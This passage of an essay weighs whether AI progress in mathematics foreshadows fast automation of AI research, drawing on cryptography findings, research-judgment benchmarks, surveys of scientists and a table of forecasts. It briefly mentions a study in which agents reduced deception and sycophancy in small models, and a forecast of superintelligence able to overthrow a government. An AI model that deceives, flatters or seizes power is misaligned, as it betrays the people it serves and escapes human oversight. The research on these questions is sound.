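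Cryptography is a more practical example. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

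On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. These findings matter outside mathematics, but cryptography rests on mathematical problems, so AI was applying its ability to a closely related field.

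The closest test of the second premise comes from AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. So AI can already do some machine-learning research better than people when there is a score to improve. But the people who set up the experiment had already decided what to measure, which is the part Wu considers hardest.

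### Choosing what to work on

AI does much worse at judging research that nobody has carried out yet. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

The best model's score of 60% is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone who flipped a coin for each pair would get between 37 and 55 right about 95% of the time, so even that score was at the top of the range expected from guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November, scoring near or below chance.

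This result is the strongest evidence against the second premise. Deciding what to try is part of research, and models that had solved famous open problems did barely better than chance at it. But the test is small, and people scored 77%, which shows that experts often disagree too. The test also covers safety research, where success may be harder to define than in capabilities research.

Patel could reply that poor judgment matters less when testing an idea takes little computing power. OpenAI could try its model on 4,000 mathematical problems without predicting which ones it would solve. A company that can run thousands of small training experiments could likewise test many ideas without predicting which will work. It can't do this with the largest training runs because they use too much computing power, so judgment matters most there. The weak *TASTE* scores and Cotra's model therefore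 suggest the same possible limit.

### Laboratories and company profits

If ability in mathematics carried over quickly to other work, one would expect large effects in science and business by now. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, testing and checking become the bottleneck.

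That bottleneck matters for the fourth premise because even if AI research produces a much better model, the model can't make cells grow faster. It could reduce the number of experiments needed by designing better ones, but the survey doesn't suggest that this is happening on a large scale yet.

The economic effects are even smaller. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

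These figures count against the idea that mathematical ability carries over by itself, but they are weak evidence against Patel, because he also thinks current systems are worse than people at almost everything. He expects general ability to come later, from automated AI research. Companies also take time to reorganize their work around a new tool, and McKinsey published its survey in August, before the strongest models of the autumn were available.

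### Forecasts of superintelligence

The forecasts in this debate are often about different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes an AI that can take over AI research from one that beats the top experts at all white-collar work. If Patel's argument is right, the first soon leads to the second, but someone who doubts its fourth premise could expect a long gap between them.

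| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows development |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Benjamin Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027, if its internal trend continues |
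| Zvi Mowshowitz | An AI that can take over AI research | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The first forecast comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano had put the chance of AI winning IMO gold by 2025 at 8%, so he hasn't always expected fast progress. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

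Superforecasters and most experts underestimated AI in mathematics, which is a reason not to dismiss the early dates. But mathematics has exact checks, so their mistake is much weaker evidence about fields that lack them. Several bold predictions about ordinary work had also already failed by September 2026.

Small differences in the assumed acceleration also change these dates a lot. At a steady 1.4 times the old rate, ten years of old progress would take about seven years. At 1.9 times, it would take a little over five years, or less than three if the rate then doubled every year. It isn't yet possible to tell from METR's data which of these cases is right.

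### What to watch in 2027

Both sides expect AI to prove more theorems, so further proofs won't settle the question. Some advances outside mathematics won't settle it either, because they would fit both Erdil's forecast and Patel's. For example, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

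Other observations would favour one side:

| What to measure | If mathematics is a preview | If mathematics is a special case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of improvement, measured as in 2026 | Well above twice the old rate and still rising | Close to twice the old rate, or falling |
| Important advances in model training | AI makes some without human direction | People still choose the ideas, and AI carries them out |
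| Agreement with experts on *TASTE* | Close to the human 77% | Still near 50% |
| Work without exact checks, such as editing a video | Large gains without training designed for each task | Gains mainly where companies build special training tasks |
| Scientists' untested hypotheses | Backlogs start to shrink | Backlogs keep growing |

The first two rows test whether AI research can keep accelerating, and the last two test whether the gains spread to other work. The answers could differ, since AI might take over most AI research in 2027 and still be poor at editing video, at least for a while.

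The rate of improvement will also be harder to measure, because Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn of the same difficulty with public models. METR would need harder tests and renewed access to a company's internal information, preferably with fewer redactions, to repeat its measurement in 2027.
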